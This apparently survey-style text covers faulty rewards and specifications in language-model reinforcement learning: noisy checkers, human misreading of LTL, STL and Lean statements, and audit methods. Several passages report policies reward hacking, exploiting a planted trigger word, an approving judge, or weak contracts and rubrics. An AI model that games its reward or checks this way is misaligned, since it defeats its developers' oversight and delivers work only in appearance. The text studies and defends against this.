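Ordinary checkers can have faults as simple as an artificially planted trigger word. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the example of a checker that accepts the first number in a response. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a language-model judge tended to approve typical opening phrases, and 94% of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:".

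In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using the correct checker for one step in ten removed most of the plateau. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it for half of the steps. In most cases, the trigger stayed in the responses, and the policy learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### The claim that training tolerates 40% wrong rewards

Earlier experiments seemed to show that reward errors matter much less. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards with a probability of 40%. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from about 5% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for correct rewards. Training collapsed when the probability of reversal was 50%.

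Each reversal applied to every response to a problem. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show why this kind of error does little harm. Reversing a whole group of rewards changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.4, the average is 0.2A. A correct answer with an advantage of +1.73 gets +0.35 on average, and a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 gets −0.12. The updates are noisier and weaker, but on average they still favour the correct answer. At p = 0.5, the average is zero.

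*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a more general condition. If errors are random, a policy learns as long as the checker accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. The "python" checker easily met this condition at the start of training but still caused a collapse. Its errors weren't random, so the policy could learn to trigger them.

The 40% figure also depends on the model, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% when trained the same way. Part of Qwen's improvement may not have needed correct rewards. When Lv and colleagues rewarded only phrases such as "First I need to", without checking answers, the score peaked at 70.2%. It later fell because the model kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space for an answer.

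Plesner and colleagues found only small losses at error rates up to 20% in a programming task. But they redrew the errors each time a problem came up, and they note that this doesn't represent a checker's persistent blind spots. An intent parser usually writes one specification per request, so a mistake in the specification recurs whenever training returns to that request.

Results for persistent errors are mixed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers in the answer key with the model's most common wrong answer. In most settings, performance stayed close to normal with up to 30% of the key wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that accuracy fell measurably with 10% wrong.

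Zhu and Kang also studied real translation errors. In their task, a model turns questions into database queries, and the reward depends on whether its query returns the same result as a human-written query, which serves as the specification. They corrected 372 of 600 examples (62%), and models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

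These losses are evidence that individual mistranslations can do harm. But a wrong query can also reject every correct answer, so the uncorrected data contained fewer useful examples as well as misleading ones. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) separates these two effects. A wrong label misleads the policy only if some response matches it. Otherwise, every response gets 0 and the example produces no update.

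### A mistake in one request and a mistake in every request

None of these experiments varied how often an intent parser repeats the same mistake, so the following argument is an inference from them.

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 flight requests with an arrival time, and the parser drops the time from one of them. Ignoring arrival times is rewarded on that request but loses reward on many of the other 9,999. Since every request trains the same network, the correct specifications should outweigh the faulty one, as they outweigh random noise. If the parser drops the time from all 10,000, ignoring arrival times never loses reward, and the policy can learn to ignore them altogether.

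If the parser drops the time from half the requests, the effect on training depends on whether the policy can predict which half, as it could in the earlier example of "before noon" and "before 12:00". When the checker credited "python" at random, with a probability of 50%, the models didn't learn to exploit it.

The closest test is in *Wrong the Same Way*, which uses a very small network and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, while keeping the number of checker errors fixed. Before training, an average of 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16.0% when all 64 shared one.

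When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, sharing the wrong answer no longer made a difference. This supports the idea that updates from other problems suppress an isolated error and reinforce a shared one. But the 16.0% is an average of ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, and the median was below the starting value. The evidence that shared errors lead to worse results than isolated ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that shared errors grow during training.

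Constraint checks are the clearest full-scale example of a repeated omission. They leave the task out of every reward, and training on them produced answers such as "config". The rising share of rubric criteria that a weak judge wrongly credits may be another example. AlphaProof is an exception because its input is the formal statement, so even a repeated mistranslation doesn't teach it to misread requests.

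Parser mistakes that look unrelated can also reward the same behaviour. A parser might drop a time from one request, a price limit from another and an airline from a third. Each omission is rare, but all three reward a policy for ignoring a condition. Counting the mistakes by type would miss this. *Wrong the Same Way* reports that two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. It recommends first fixing errors that reward mistakes the model already makes on many prompts.

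### False positives in real test suites

Test suites for code provide examples of errors that are persistent but mostly specific to one task. If three tests miss a bug in a sorting program, they will miss it every time, but the same bug may be useless in a program that counts vowels.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how such errors affect training. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. It used 250 short Python problems from MBPP, a public benchmark with about three tests per problem. One group of models trained on those tests, and the other trained on about 105 automatically generated tests per problem from MBPP+, an extended version of the benchmark. Each group had five runs of 400 steps, all starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct.

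On 292 new problems, the models trained on the larger test suites did better by 0.20 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). Zhang had decided in advance to treat any loss below 1.5 points as small, so this is a null result. However, the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points.

The null result is weaker evidence than it looks because neither group learned much. Scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 on the rest of the test set. The largest loss plausibly consistent with the data, 0.75 points, would be about a third of the average gain.

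Zhang also checked all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of problems with the extra tests or how they were run. For example, some tests rejected correct code. The larger suites were therefore also an imperfect standard for comparison.

The share of credited programs that were false positives stayed near 15% throughout training. For 9 of the 11 problems that Zhang examined, the typical wrong output made up at least as large a share of false positives in untrained models as in trained ones. This suggests that the tests were crediting mistakes the models already made, not ones the policy had learned to make during training. Two other model families showed no growth either, even in runs of 800 steps, although the test on one of them could have missed a moderate rise.

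This fits the argument about isolated mistakes, but it isn't a controlled comparison with the "python" experiment. Zhang used different models and a different task, and the models learned far less from the correct reward. A larger model with longer training might learn a habit that passes many weak test suites, such as handling only the simplest inputs.

### How to test the argument

The omission experiment proposed earlier could test this if it kept the number of mistranslations constant and changed only their distribution. Suppose each of 10,000 requests contains one of ten equally common kinds of condition, such as arrival time, price limit or number of stopovers. Four copies of a model would train on the same requests with different specifications.

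| Training set | Conditions missing from the specifications | Faulty specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | None | 0 |
| Scattered | 100 of each kind, chosen at random | 1,000 |
| Repeated | All 1,000 arrival times | 1,000 |
| Tied to wording | 100 of each kind, always where the condition opens the request | 1,000 |

The researchers would then test all four copies on new requests with faithful specifications and report the results by type of condition and by wording. If the argument is right, the "scattered" copy should do almost as well as the "faithful" one, the "repeated" copy should ignore arrival times but follow the other conditions, and the copy trained on errors tied to wording should ignore any condition at the start of a request. If the "scattered" copy fails as often as the "repeated" one, individual mistakes do not act like noise.

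The experiment would need tasks where ignoring a condition makes the reward easier to earn, as when the cheapest flight misses an arrival deadline. Otherwise, training would not favor the mistake. The experiment would also need several learning rates, because in *Wrong the Same Way* an error confined to one problem shrank at low learning rates and grew at high ones.

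## How well people can check a specification

Errors that recur across many requests do the most damage in training, and someone who reads even a small sample of specifications has a chance to catch them first. This is the usual argument for a written specification over a learned reward model. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) makes a similar argument for mathematics, where a statement can be far shorter than its proof. The argument holds only if people can tell from reading a specification which outputs it would accept.

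Researchers have mostly assumed that people can check a specification. For *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

### Judging plans for capture the flag

Siu and colleagues ran their own test with signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time windows and measured quantities to LTL's operators. For example, an STL formula can require a robot's speed to stay below 2 from second 10 to second 20.

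The participants were 62 adults, some from a pool of public volunteers and some from research groups in formal methods. Each judged 30 cases. A case showed the starting positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a specification for the blue team's plans. To win, blue has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players. Participants chose one of three answers:

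- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because a plan can satisfy it and still lose.

On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. That is better than the 33% expected from guessing randomly among three answers, but worse than the 50% they would have averaged by approving every specification without reading it, since half were valid.

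Participants approved specifications more often than not, both when the specifications were valid and when they allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Suppose a specification requires blue to reach the flag and avoid red players, but doesn't require blue to bring the flag home. A reader who pictures a normal game imagines the flag coming home and approves, although a plan that stops at the flag also satisfies the specification.

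When a specification omits a requirement, good outputs usually still meet the specification, so a reader who imagines a good output sees nothing wrong. But training may lead the policy to a bad output that also meets the specification and is easier to produce.

Approval bias can make a review nearly useless, because a reviewer who approves nearly everything filters out few faulty specifications. *Verus-SpecGym* found that 36% of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications were faulty in its tests. Suppose hypothetically that reviewers approved 80% of the good specifications and 60% of the faulty ones. Faulty specifications would then make up 30% of those approved. If reviewers approved only 20% of the faulty ones, the share would fall to 12%.

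Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. It was only about a tenth of a standard deviation higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score better, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

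Siu and colleagues showed participants the specifications as raw formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main obstacle. People probably have the same difficulty with rubrics, which are already in English. Each line of the bicarbonate rubric makes sense by itself, but a reader has to add up the weights to discover that an unsafe answer can outscore a safe one.

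The 45% may not apply to real reviews. Participants had only just learned the task and earned 67 cents for each correct answer, while an engineer reviewing a robot's specification knows the robot and has more to lose. The approval bias is more likely to appear in real reviews, because an earlier study also found it in people trained in Z, another specification language.

### Reading formulas and writing them

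Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying how people misunderstand LTL after a robotics talk in which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to the logic. The team gave short translation exercises to students on a logic course and to researchers who had used LTL before.

| Group | Wrong when writing a formula from English | Wrong when putting a formula into English |
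|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

People made about twice as many errors when they wrote formulas as when they read them. This is encouraging for intent parsers, because the parser writes the formula and the reviewer only has to read it. But even the researchers misread 15% of the formulas. At that rate, if errors were independent, someone reading ten such formulas would misread at least one about 80% of the time. Everyday formulas may be easier, since Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had produced many mistakes in an earlier round.

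A reviewer's misreading is most dangerous when it hides the parser's mistake. About half of the 2021 students and 9 of the 11 in 2022 confused the strong until with the weak one, which doesn't require the awaited event to happen. Suppose a parser translates "stay out of the corridor until the door is open" with the strong until. A reviewer who makes the students' mistake will think the formula is the simple restriction the user wanted, and approve it. The robot will then get no reward for waiting if the door never opens. The two mistakes may often occur together, because the ordinary meaning of "until" can mislead both the parser and the reviewer.

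Another exercise used a formula requiring that whenever a red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. A light that never comes on also satisfies this formula, so a policy rewarded for meeting it could leave the light off. Several people missed this case and wrote that the light blinks forever. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias. They suggest that people might have avoided the error if the exercise had also asked for one sequence that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't.

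They also asked participants whether a particular sequence of steps satisfied a formula. Misconceptions appeared in 4 of the researchers' 116 answers (3%) and 78 of the students' 612 (13%). Some people may have guessed correctly, since these were yes-or-no questions, and the experimenters had already chosen sequences that would expose common misunderstandings. Still, the researchers made far fewer mistakes about particular sequences than about a formula's general meaning.

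Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found signs of the same bias. Participants generally found it harder to recognise that a sequence broke a formula than that it satisfied one. Asking about a concrete case reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### Non-experts who write objectives and predict behaviour

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), a paper from the Reinforcement Learning Conference, reported a study of people without expertise in AI. The tasks involved a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to collect a passenger and keep its battery charged.

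Fifteen people watched videos of the desired behaviour and specified it as both a goal and a reward. For the goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. For the reward, they filled in a table of points, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. They got 82% of the goals and 53% of the rewards wrong.

The most common mistake in the goals was to include a fact that was true only partway through the task. For example, a participant might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot puts the suitcase down before the end. If the goal also requires the suitcase to be on the floor, no final state can satisfy it. These participants knew what they wanted because they had just watched it, but they still wrote down something else, so an intent parser that translated their lists perfectly would have produced the wrong objective.

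The presentation was part of the problem. When Rani and colleagues added animations showing which facts became false, five participants got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards right.

Another 15 people did the reverse. They saw a correct goal or reward and chose which of three videos showed the resulting behaviour. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. The capture-the-flag test also offered three answers, so the much higher scores here aren't due to better odds of guessing correctly.

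Rani's participants had only three behaviours to compare, while Siu's had to consider every plan that a specification allowed, including plans nobody had shown them. This made Rani's question easier in a way that matters for review. Every specification in the prediction task was also correct, so nobody had to reject one. The result shows that people can connect a simple specification with its consequences, but not how often they would object to a faulty one. The tasks were small, with six or seven facts each, and 15 people are too few for a precise estimate.

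### Expert review of Lean statements

Mathematicians who review Lean statements have an advantage over all these participants because they know both the subject and the language. According to Xena, they can usually check a statement easily unless it rests on thousands of lines of unchecked definitions.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how much work a short statement with trusted definitions can save. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the AI model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that by 21 November the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib had confirmed that Alpöge's code establishes the hypothesis in the form Mathlib gives it. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared full confidence in the proof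 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Nobody had to understand the argument first, because Mathlib already contained the statement, as it did for Fermat's Last Theorem.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes an audit of about ten thousand Lean problems in the five most widely used test sets. Flawed statements were common, even though researchers trusted these test sets. Some statements left out a necessary condition, and others were wrong because Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers and any number divided by zero as 0.

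A careful reader can easily miss the second kind of flaw. In Lean, the claim that (a − b) + b = a is false for natural numbers, although it looks like school algebra. If a = 3 and b = 5, then a − b is 0, so the left side is 5 rather than 3. The definition of subtraction is short and comes from a trusted library, but a reader who assumes it works as it does in school will still approve the statement. Working out one case where b is larger than a reveals the problem.

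Lean's developers and users are trying to make statements easier to review. The Lean project asks contributors to its public benchmark, lean-eval, for problems they can state mostly with existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of extra setup, and reviewers examine each one. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) advises mathematicians to learn to read Lean even if an AI model writes all of it.

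HumanLean, a system from Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich, is designed to make Lean code more readable. *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that the group built it after finding mismatches between papers and their Lean code in publications from OpenAI and the company Axiom, and across 29 other AI-assisted proofs. In several cases, the code proved the result by a different method from the one in the paper. HumanLean adds the assumptions and outside results that a paper relies on, which makes it easier to compare the code with the paper. The group used Lean to formalize nine papers on various topics, and human reviewers found no mismatches.

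Nine papers are too few to show that mismatches are rare. If 28% of such translations contained one, a sample of nine would still have none about 5% of the time. The result also depends on the reviewers, who may have shared the tendency to approve. A stronger test would mix in translations with known errors and count how many the reviewers caught.

Leonardo de Moura, a co-founder of the organisation that develops Lean, doubts that another AI tool is the solution. In Cole's report, he calls mistakes in stating problems "serious" but worries less about a proof that follows a different argument from the paper's. Readable code still helps people check the statement because, as Vechev points out, there are too few experts to check everything AI systems now produce.

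### Asking about outputs instead of formulas

A reviewer asked only to approve a specification can say yes without noticing a fault. Siu and colleagues propose showing reviewers several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that they can't simply agree with what they see. They also recommend showing example plans alongside the specification.

In Lahiri's example of an ambiguous request to "remove duplicates", a user who can't read either formula can still look at the two resulting lists and pick the right one. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) describes a tool that works in a similar way for mathematicians who want to translate their own papers into Lean. When the tool detects more than one reading of a statement, it stops and asks the mathematician, in ordinary mathematical language, which one is meant. An error can still get through if the tool misses the ambiguity and uses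 the wrong reading without asking.

Whether a reviewer notices a missing rule depends on which situations they check. If a reviewer checks ten random situations against one of the rule lists that Arunkumar and colleagues studied, the chance that at least one reveals a missing rule is about 65% for the most important rule and about 21% for the least important. The reviewer would need to check about 130 random situations to have a 95% chance of noticing that the least important rule is missing.

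When a specification will serve as a reward, the most useful example is the easiest output that earns full credit, because training is likely to find it. For the one-line sorting contract, that output is an empty list, and for the flight specification without "before noon", it is the flight that lands at 14:00. Anyone who made these requests could reject these outputs at a glance, even if they would have approved the specification.

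Checking a specification works less well when the output is hard to judge. A patient shown an answer that recommends 780 units of bicarbonate may not know that the dose is dangerous, so a physician still has to review it. A short extract can make the physician's job easier if it includes the error.

Developers can also wait and use the policy's own outputs as examples. Tan discovered the empty cowbell contract by reading programs the policy had written, but by then the policy had already learned to return 0.

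## Checking translations automatically and limiting the damage of errors

Tan could have found the flaw in the cowbell contract before training by searching for a trivial program that satisfied it. Software can run that search, and several other checks, on far more specifications than people can read.

### Translating the specification back into words

One check turns the specification back into ordinary language and compares the result with the request. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) uses this check repeatedly for STL, the logic with time windows. A language model translates the request into a formula, and a separate component describes the formula in words. This component doesn't see the request, because it might then describe what the user asked for instead of what the formula requires. The user accepts the description or writes a correction, for up to ten rounds. In the large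 tests, a panel of three language models took the user's place.

One request was that a projector's blackout blind remain closed for the next five minutes. The parser used F ("at some point") where it needed G ("throughout"), so the description read that the blind "is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The description lets users catch an error that few would spot in the formula.

The panel agreed with experts on 398 of 400 labelled cases and rejected 150 of the 151 mistranslations. Two models that compared requests directly with formulas agreed with experts 92.8% and 94.4% of the time. Each of these models worked alone and on a different set of cases, so part of the difference may come from the panel's use of three judges.

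Qwen3.8-Max, one of the two strongest parsers, got 88.6% of 500 requirements right on the first attempt. With the loop, the panel accepted a formula for 99.2%, after an average of 0.19 corrections per request. The 99.2% counts formulas the panel accepted, whether or not they were correct, but experts confirmed 629 of 634 formulas that the loop had accepted, so few acceptances can have been wrong. On a smaller test set, the same parser reached 99.5% with specific corrections, compared with 89.9% when told only to try again.

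Ye and Yin also tested what happens with a less reliable judge, by making it wrongly accept formulas at a rate of 10%.

| Parser | Correct with the normal judge | Correct with the unreliable judge | Accepted by the unreliable judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.0% | 37.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0% | 62.5% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98.0% | 96.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 99.5% | 97.4% | 100.0% |

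The judge's mistakes affect weak parsers most because these parsers submit more wrong formulas, each of which the judge might accept. Fewer than half of the accepted formulas from the weakest parser in the table were correct.

Real users also tried the loop and accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions. This acceptance rate doesn't measure accuracy, because people tend to approve specifications, correct or not.

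Back-translation fails when the description is as ambiguous as the request. Suppose a parser translates "stay out of the corridor until the door is open" with the strong until, which requires the door to open. The description "the robot is not in the corridor until the door is open" would match the request almost word for word, so the check would pass. A more useful description would state that the door must open at some point. The check also can't recover a condition that the user never wrote down, although a person reading the description may remember it.

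### Testing a specification on known outputs

Testing a specification on examples avoids the problem of ambiguous wording. The tester takes an input with a known correct output and checks that the specification accepts that output, then alters the output and checks that the specification rejects the altered version. A specification that rejects the correct output is too strict, and one that accepts the altered output is too weak.

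A computer can run ordinary tests directly. But a Dafny contract may contain conditions such as "for every whole number", which no program can check by trying each case. Lahiri therefore tests contracts symbolically, using a verifier to prove whether the contract allows a particular output.

For example, human graders had labelled as "strong" a contract for finding the elements that two lists share. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct output is 2, 3. The contract still accepts the output after the 3 is deleted, which shows that it doesn't require every shared element to be included. On roughly 150 Dafny specifications, the automated results agreed closely with the existing labels.

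The result depends on which alterations the tester tries. If the tester swaps two numbers in the correct output 1, 2, 3, the one-line sorting contract rejects 1, 3, 2 and appears sound. Deleting a number instead exposes the fault, because the contract accepts 1, 3.

Example tests can catch errors that a model misses when it reads the specification, as happened with the judge in *Verus-SpecGym*. But the tests need correct outputs, which come with contest problems but usually not with requests for travel advice. An example can also fail to expose an error. If the cheapest flight in the example happens to arrive before noon, the test won't reveal that the parser dropped the noon deadline.

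### Asking about the readings that differ

If nobody knows the correct output, the system can ask the user to choose between two possible outputs. A parser can produce several translations of the same request and search for an input on which they disagree. For "remove duplicates", the two readings give different outputs for the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 but the same output for 1, 2, 3. A question that splits the remaining translations evenly eliminates half of them, so three such questions can be enough to choose among eight.

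Sometimes the request lacks a value that an example can't supply. Ye and Yin's loop includes a step that looks for missing information, such as a time limit, and asks one short question without suggesting an answer. They count these answers together with corrections of wrong formulas, so their averages don't show how much the questions contributed.

Users have to answer the questions, which would take a lot of their time for a training set with 100,000 requests. The method also catches an error only when the translations disagree. If the parser drops "before noon" in all eight translations, they give the same result for every flight and the system asks no question. Generating translations with different models makes this less likely, but different models often make the same mistakes.

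### Searching for a bad answer with full marks

An adversarial search begins with the specification and tries to cheat it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, apply this to rubrics with a method called RubricArmor, which works in rounds:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but seriously fails the task, and names the defect.
2. A verifier marks the answer against the rubric. If it earns full marks, a quality judge decides whether the defect is real and serious. This judge sees the task, the answer and the named defect, but not the rubric.
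3. A repair model changes the rubric so that it detects the defect.
4. The verifier confirms that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria are intact.

The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris. The attacker answers that Paris is the capital of France, a country in Asia, and the repaired rubric also checks France's location.

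Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. Rubrics written from the prompt alone identified the better response 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. Both parts of the attack contributed, since RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but didn't try to make them bad. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better criteria.

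Training on the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models, though the differences were often small. Qwen2.5-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.9% to 30.2% with ordinary generated rubrics and to 33.6% with RubricArmor. The newer Qwen3-4B rose from 40.0% to 41.7% with ordinary rubrics and to 42.4% with RubricArmor.

The search looks only for bad answers that pass, not for good answers that fail, so it could miss an unnecessary requirement to use a particular software library. It also counts an attack only if the answer earns full marks, so it would miss the flaw in the bicarbonate rubric. That rubric ranks a dangerous answer above a safe one, but no answer recommending 780 units can earn full marks, because one criterion requires a dose of about 150.

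The same model also plays every role except the verifier. If it wrongly classes 780 units as a safe dose, it won't use that dose in an attack, and as a quality judge it would dismiss the defect if another model proposed it. Each rubric takes many model calls to produce, but the developer makes them only once, before training.

### Two agents and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

For a long formal text, an AI agent can compare the original with the translation piece by piece. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) used this method on Anthropic's Lean proof in September 2026. One agent compared published statements from selected parts of the mathematical literature with the Lean code and reported the differences. A second agent then checked the report against both texts, challenged the apparent mismatches and looked for Lean statements that the first agent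 had missed. It corrected some of the first agent's findings.

The final theorem is the right one, but several intermediate results differ from the published versions. The proof relies on showing that some elliptic curves, which are given by a certain kind of cubic equation, are "modular", or linked to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. The literature defines this link geometrically, for example through a map onto the curve. The Lean definition instead requires numbers obtained by counting the curve's solutions modulo primes to match the coefficients of a modular form. A theorem connecting the two definitions would show that the Lean result implies the published one, but the agents did not find such a theorem in the code.

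Other results cover only the special curves that the proof needs. Asher found no established error in either the literature or the Lean code. As with the Navier–Stokes proof, the differences matter only to someone who wants a translation of the published argument itself.

This kind of audit can find mismatches that neither Lean's kernel nor a test would detect, and it gives a human expert a short list of places to look. However, the audit covered only selected parts of a 13-million-line proof, and failing to find a connecting theorem doesn't prove that none exists. The audit's error rate is also unknown. Someone could measure it by planting known mismatches in a copy of the code and counting how many the agents report.

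### Parsers trained against automated judges

Most of these checks rely on the judgment of a language model, which can make the same kinds of mistake as the parser. Adding a second model to check the first introduces the same problem again. Training makes the problem worse, because developers also use automated judges to reward parsers.

*FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained an autoformalizer this way on 859 mathematical statements without reference translations. The reward was 1 if Lean accepted the output as well formed and a language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged that it meant the same as the English, and 0 otherwise.

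Removing either half of the reward ruined the training. Without the language model, the parser learned to give the same simple, irrelevant Lean statement for every problem. Without the Lean check, it copied the English problem into its answer, which the language model accepted as consistent. With both checks, the pass rate on a new set of undergraduate problems rose from 2.4% to 9.6%.

Those percentages come from a different judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which makes many mistakes. On undergraduate mathematics it accepted 79% of correct translations and about 20% of deliberately altered ones. If those rates hold for the new problems, the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out, and the true success rate after training is about 10%. But another model generated the altered translations, and a parser trained to pass one language model's checks may make different mistakes that language models in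 general fail to detect. The 20% would then be too low.

The judge is even less reliable when it checks several translations of the same problem, which may also help explain the gap between automated and expert ratings on miniF2F. Given eight wrong translations, it would reject all of them only about 16% of the time if its mistakes were independent. Huang and colleagues therefore gave it only the first well-formed translation of each problem.

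A reward can also leave out the request altogether. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, first trained a parser on more than 200,000 pairs of requirements and LTL formulas, then improved it with reinforcement learning. The reward has three parts:

R = α·(the output parses) + β·(the formula is neither impossible nor always true) − γ·(repairs needed)

The reward does not depend on the requirement, so a parser that answered every request with "eventually p" would earn the maximum reward. In the finished system, 86% of outputs passed the logical checks, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula, so at most a third of the formulas that passed were equivalent to the reference.

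The reinforcement learning still helped, since the number of matches fell by more than 30% without it. The parser had already learned to translate from examples, so the reward probably mainly removed malformed attempts. With longer training, a reward that doesn't depend on the request would do nothing to keep the parser's translations faithful to it.

A judge that supplies the reward becomes part of the parser's objective, just as the parser's specifications become part of the policy's objective. High approval from that judge after training shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence that the translations are faithful. An audit needs a check that was not used to train the parser or choose between versions of it. The check is more independent if it relies on something other than a model's reading, such as outputs known to be correct or the verdict of the person who made the request.

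### What 300 clean specifications can establish

Suppose an independent reviewer examines 300 randomly chosen specifications and finds no faults. If a share p of all specifications is faulty, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the reviewer can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 specifications with no faults.

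The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. A reviewer who notices 40% of them can rule out only fault rates above about 2.5%.

Even a true rate of 1% can be too high, because some specifications yield more rewards than others. Suppose 1% of the tasks are faulty and have a trivial solution, and the policy passes 30% of its attempts on those tasks and 0.3% on the rest. In 100,000 attempts, it earns 300 rewards from 1,000 attempts on the faulty tasks and 297 from 99,000 attempts on the faithful ones, so about half of its rewards come from the faulty tasks. If it learns to solve the faulty tasks every time and doesn't improve on the others, the faulty tasks' share of rewards rises to 77%.

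Reading rewarded outputs is a much faster way to find such a fault. In this example, a random sample of ten rewarded outputs from the start of training would include at least one from a faulty task 99.9% of the time. The advantage is greatest when the faithful tasks are hard. If the policy could already solve half of them, the faulty tasks would supply only about 2% of the rewards, even if the policy exploited them every time.

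The sampling has to continue during training because exploits may emerge late. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, graded a medical policy's answers every 20 steps with the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much per token, so it is affordable for occasional checks but not for grading every training response.

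Both judges used the same criteria, so this comparison detects wrongly awarded credit but not a missing criterion. The reference panels and the self-internalization gap described earlier have the same limitation. To find an omission, someone has to compare a high-scoring output with the original request.

### Treating the specification as evidence

Audits never find every fault, so some designs try to limit the harm from those that remain. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats a written reward as evidence about what its author wants. The authors assume that a designer writes a reward that works well in the situations the designer has in mind. In other situations, several different intentions may be consistent with the same reward. By Bayes' rule,

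P(intent | specification) ∝ P(specification | intent) × P(intent)

The first factor on the right is large if following the specification in the expected situations would have served that intent. In a small simulated world, the designer specified rewards for grass, dirt and a goal but did not anticipate lava. A planner that took the reward literally walked across the lava, while one that considered other possible intentions and avoided outcomes that would be bad under some of them usually went around it.

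A traveller might write "the cheapest flight" after seeing a timetable where the cheapest flights all arrive in the morning. The instruction fits both a traveller who cares only about price and one who also has an appointment at noon. If the cheapest flight one day lands at 14:00, the two would choose different flights. Suppose a suitable flight is worth 200 minus its price, and a late one is worth nothing to the traveller with the appointment.

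| Flight | Value if only price matters | Value with an appointment at noon |
|---|---|---|
| 90, arrives 14:00 | 110 | 0 |
| 120, arrives 11:00 | 80 | 80 |
| 200, arrives 10:00 | 0 | 0 |

A planner that maximises the worst case picks the flight at 120, while one that maximises the average value picks it if the chance of an appointment is above 27%.

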